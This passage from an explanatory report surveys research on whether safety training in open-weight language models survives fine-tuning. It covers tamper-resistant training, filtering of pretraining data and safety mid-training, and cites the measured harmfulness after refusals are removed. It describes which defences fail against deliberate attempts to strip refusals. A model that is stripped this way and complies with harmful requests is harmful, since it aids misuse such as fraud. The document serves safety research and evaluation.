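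None of these comparisons separates the training recipe from the model's size and data, so they don't show that one developer's safety training lasts longer than another's. They also leave out Nemotron, Gemma 4 and the Muse models. A proper test would take two copies of one base model, give each a different developer's safety training, and then fine-tune both in the same way. Nemotron would be the easiest place to start because NVIDIA has published its data and recipe.

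### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build resistance to tampering into the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training and teaches the model to stay safe afterwards. The paper described TAR as the first method to hold up under the paper's own rigorous testing, and as a sign that progress was possible.

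Later tests have been less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Hossain and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3 8B released by TAR's developers. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, a modest gain. But even before any tampering, it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. About eight points of that drop came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

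Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models. None withstood the full range of tampering. Two defences reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

After some tuning, a method called Booster did better against a much weaker attack, reducing harmfulness in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This kind of training may therefore help when a little harmful text has slipped into somebody's fine-tuning data, even though it fails against a person trying to remove the refusals. Developers also tend to overestimate these defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred.

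### Leaving the knowledge out

If post-training doesn't remove knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from acquiring it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help in making weapons. Their filter first searched for suspicious keywords. In one version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

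The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, but no worse on general tests. Their scores on that subject stayed low for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as long as the effects of the best post-training methods lasted.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred can probably run more. They think good data may be harder to obtain. The research dataset they trained on, together with its tests and its counterparts for other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information.

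Filtering has other limits:

- **Information in the prompt.** When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held up when the model also received further training. On the other hand, a person who already has the right document gains less from the model.
- **Tendencies.** Filtering out toxic text has not made models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general behaviour. It would do little about the fake bank email, which a model can put together from ordinary knowledge of banks and emails.
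- **Scale.** The models were small, handled only text and had no chat training. The tests mostly used multiple-choice questions.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in October 2026. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they re-tested the same models and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse. They ran each test only three times, and results varied by several points between runs, but their findings are still a reason not to treat the 10,000-step result as a guarantee. Filtering still helps against anyone who doesn't retrain the model, because the model lacks the knowledge when it is released.

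Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further than filtering. During pre-training, they periodically trained the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical articles as one trained only with filtering. They used medical text only as a test case, but it also illustrates a drawback of the approach. The same knowledge can help a doctor and a poisoner, and making it hard to relearn hinders both. Given Rosati and colleagues' result, it is also unclear whether DETER would hold up in a similar re-test.

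### Safety training before SFT

Unlike filtering, which removes knowledge, safety mid-training tries to make good behaviour last. *Safety Mid-Training*, by Zhao and colleagues, proposes adding this stage between pre-training and SFT. For each prompt, whether harmful or ordinary, the base model writes a short document covering the user's goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. It also writes a reasoning trace that leads from these to an answer. A larger Qwen model rejects poor outputs. The training set, built from 185,000 prompts, has about 200 million tokens.

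Zhao and colleagues argue that later training on general tasks should preserve the habit of considering consequences, because harmful and ordinary requests follow the same pattern.

They compared this with two earlier datasets that also introduce safety before SFT. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after SFT, once with safety examples making up half of the SFT data and once with none:

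| Data used before SFT | Qwen3-1.7B, half | Qwen3-1.7B, none | Qwen3-4B, half | Qwen3-4B, none | Qwen3-8B, half | Qwen3-8B, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pretraining | 12.4 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 12.3 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 18.0 |
| Safety mid-training | 8.9 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

All three looked safe when SFT included safety examples. When it didn't, attacks succeeded about two to four times as often as before on the models trained with the two older datasets, but at most 1.5 times as often on the mid-trained ones. The older datasets were much larger, at 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion tokens. Teaching safety early is evidently not enough, and the kind of data matters more than the amount.

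The benefit also persisted through reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues left safety out of a later round of GRPO on Qwen3-4B, the final safety score was 13.2 points lower for the ordinary base model and 1.4 points lower for the mid-trained one.

Part of this durability may come from testing the mid-trained models with SFT on reasoning traces they had written themselves. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that a model loses less safety when it trains on its own answers. When Zhao and colleagues used traces written by Claude instead, the success rate of attacks on the mid-trained Qwen3-4B, averaged over all their SFT mixes, rose from 5.9% to 9.4%. Most of the benefit of mid-training remained, since the rate was 26.2% for a model trained on Claude's traces without it.

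These experiments tested only later training on harmless data. They suggest that safety mid-training could help a hospital or small company that fine-tunes a model in good faith. They don't show that it would stop someone who trains the model on harmful answers, and the history of TAR is a reason not to assume it would.

### What the five developers do

Filtering is the only one of these remedies in common use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues list Meta and Google's Gemma 3 report among those that mention filtering pre-training data for harmful content, but found that no developer gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Gemma or Llama lacks dangerous knowledge as the *Deep Ignorance* models do.

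It is unclear whether any of the five developers trains its models to resist tampering. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, but that could mean more training of the usual kind. Meta already has a mid-training stage for Muse Glimmer, so it could add safety training there without creating a new stage. Any developer that does train for tamper resistance could show it by publishing violation rates from before and after a standard round of harmless fine-tuning.

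### How much the weakness matters

A common reply is that the danger depends on what the model can do, not on whether it refuses. Toh and Jain, who want to restrict access to the most capable models, accept this for weaker ones because an altered copy can do only limited harm, which the benefits of open weights outweigh. For example, a small model that will write the fake bank email adds little to what a fraudster can already do.

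Removing refusals can also damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful answers and ignored general ability, the general knowledge score of one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to every request but give little useful help. This offers limited protection against misuse, because every model they tested could also become highly harmful while keeping most of its ability.

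The reply becomes weaker as open-weight models improve. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put them six to twelve months behind the best closed models. The original version of Muse Spark probably reached Meta's "high risk" category before safeguards, and it now has a successor with open weights. Meta found that the successor met its release thresholds, but this is reassuring only if the assessment did not rely on refusals that a user can train away.

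Before publishing the weights, developers could settle much of this by testing what their models can do with refusals removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents from 2025 that leading open-weight developers were running such tests thoroughly.
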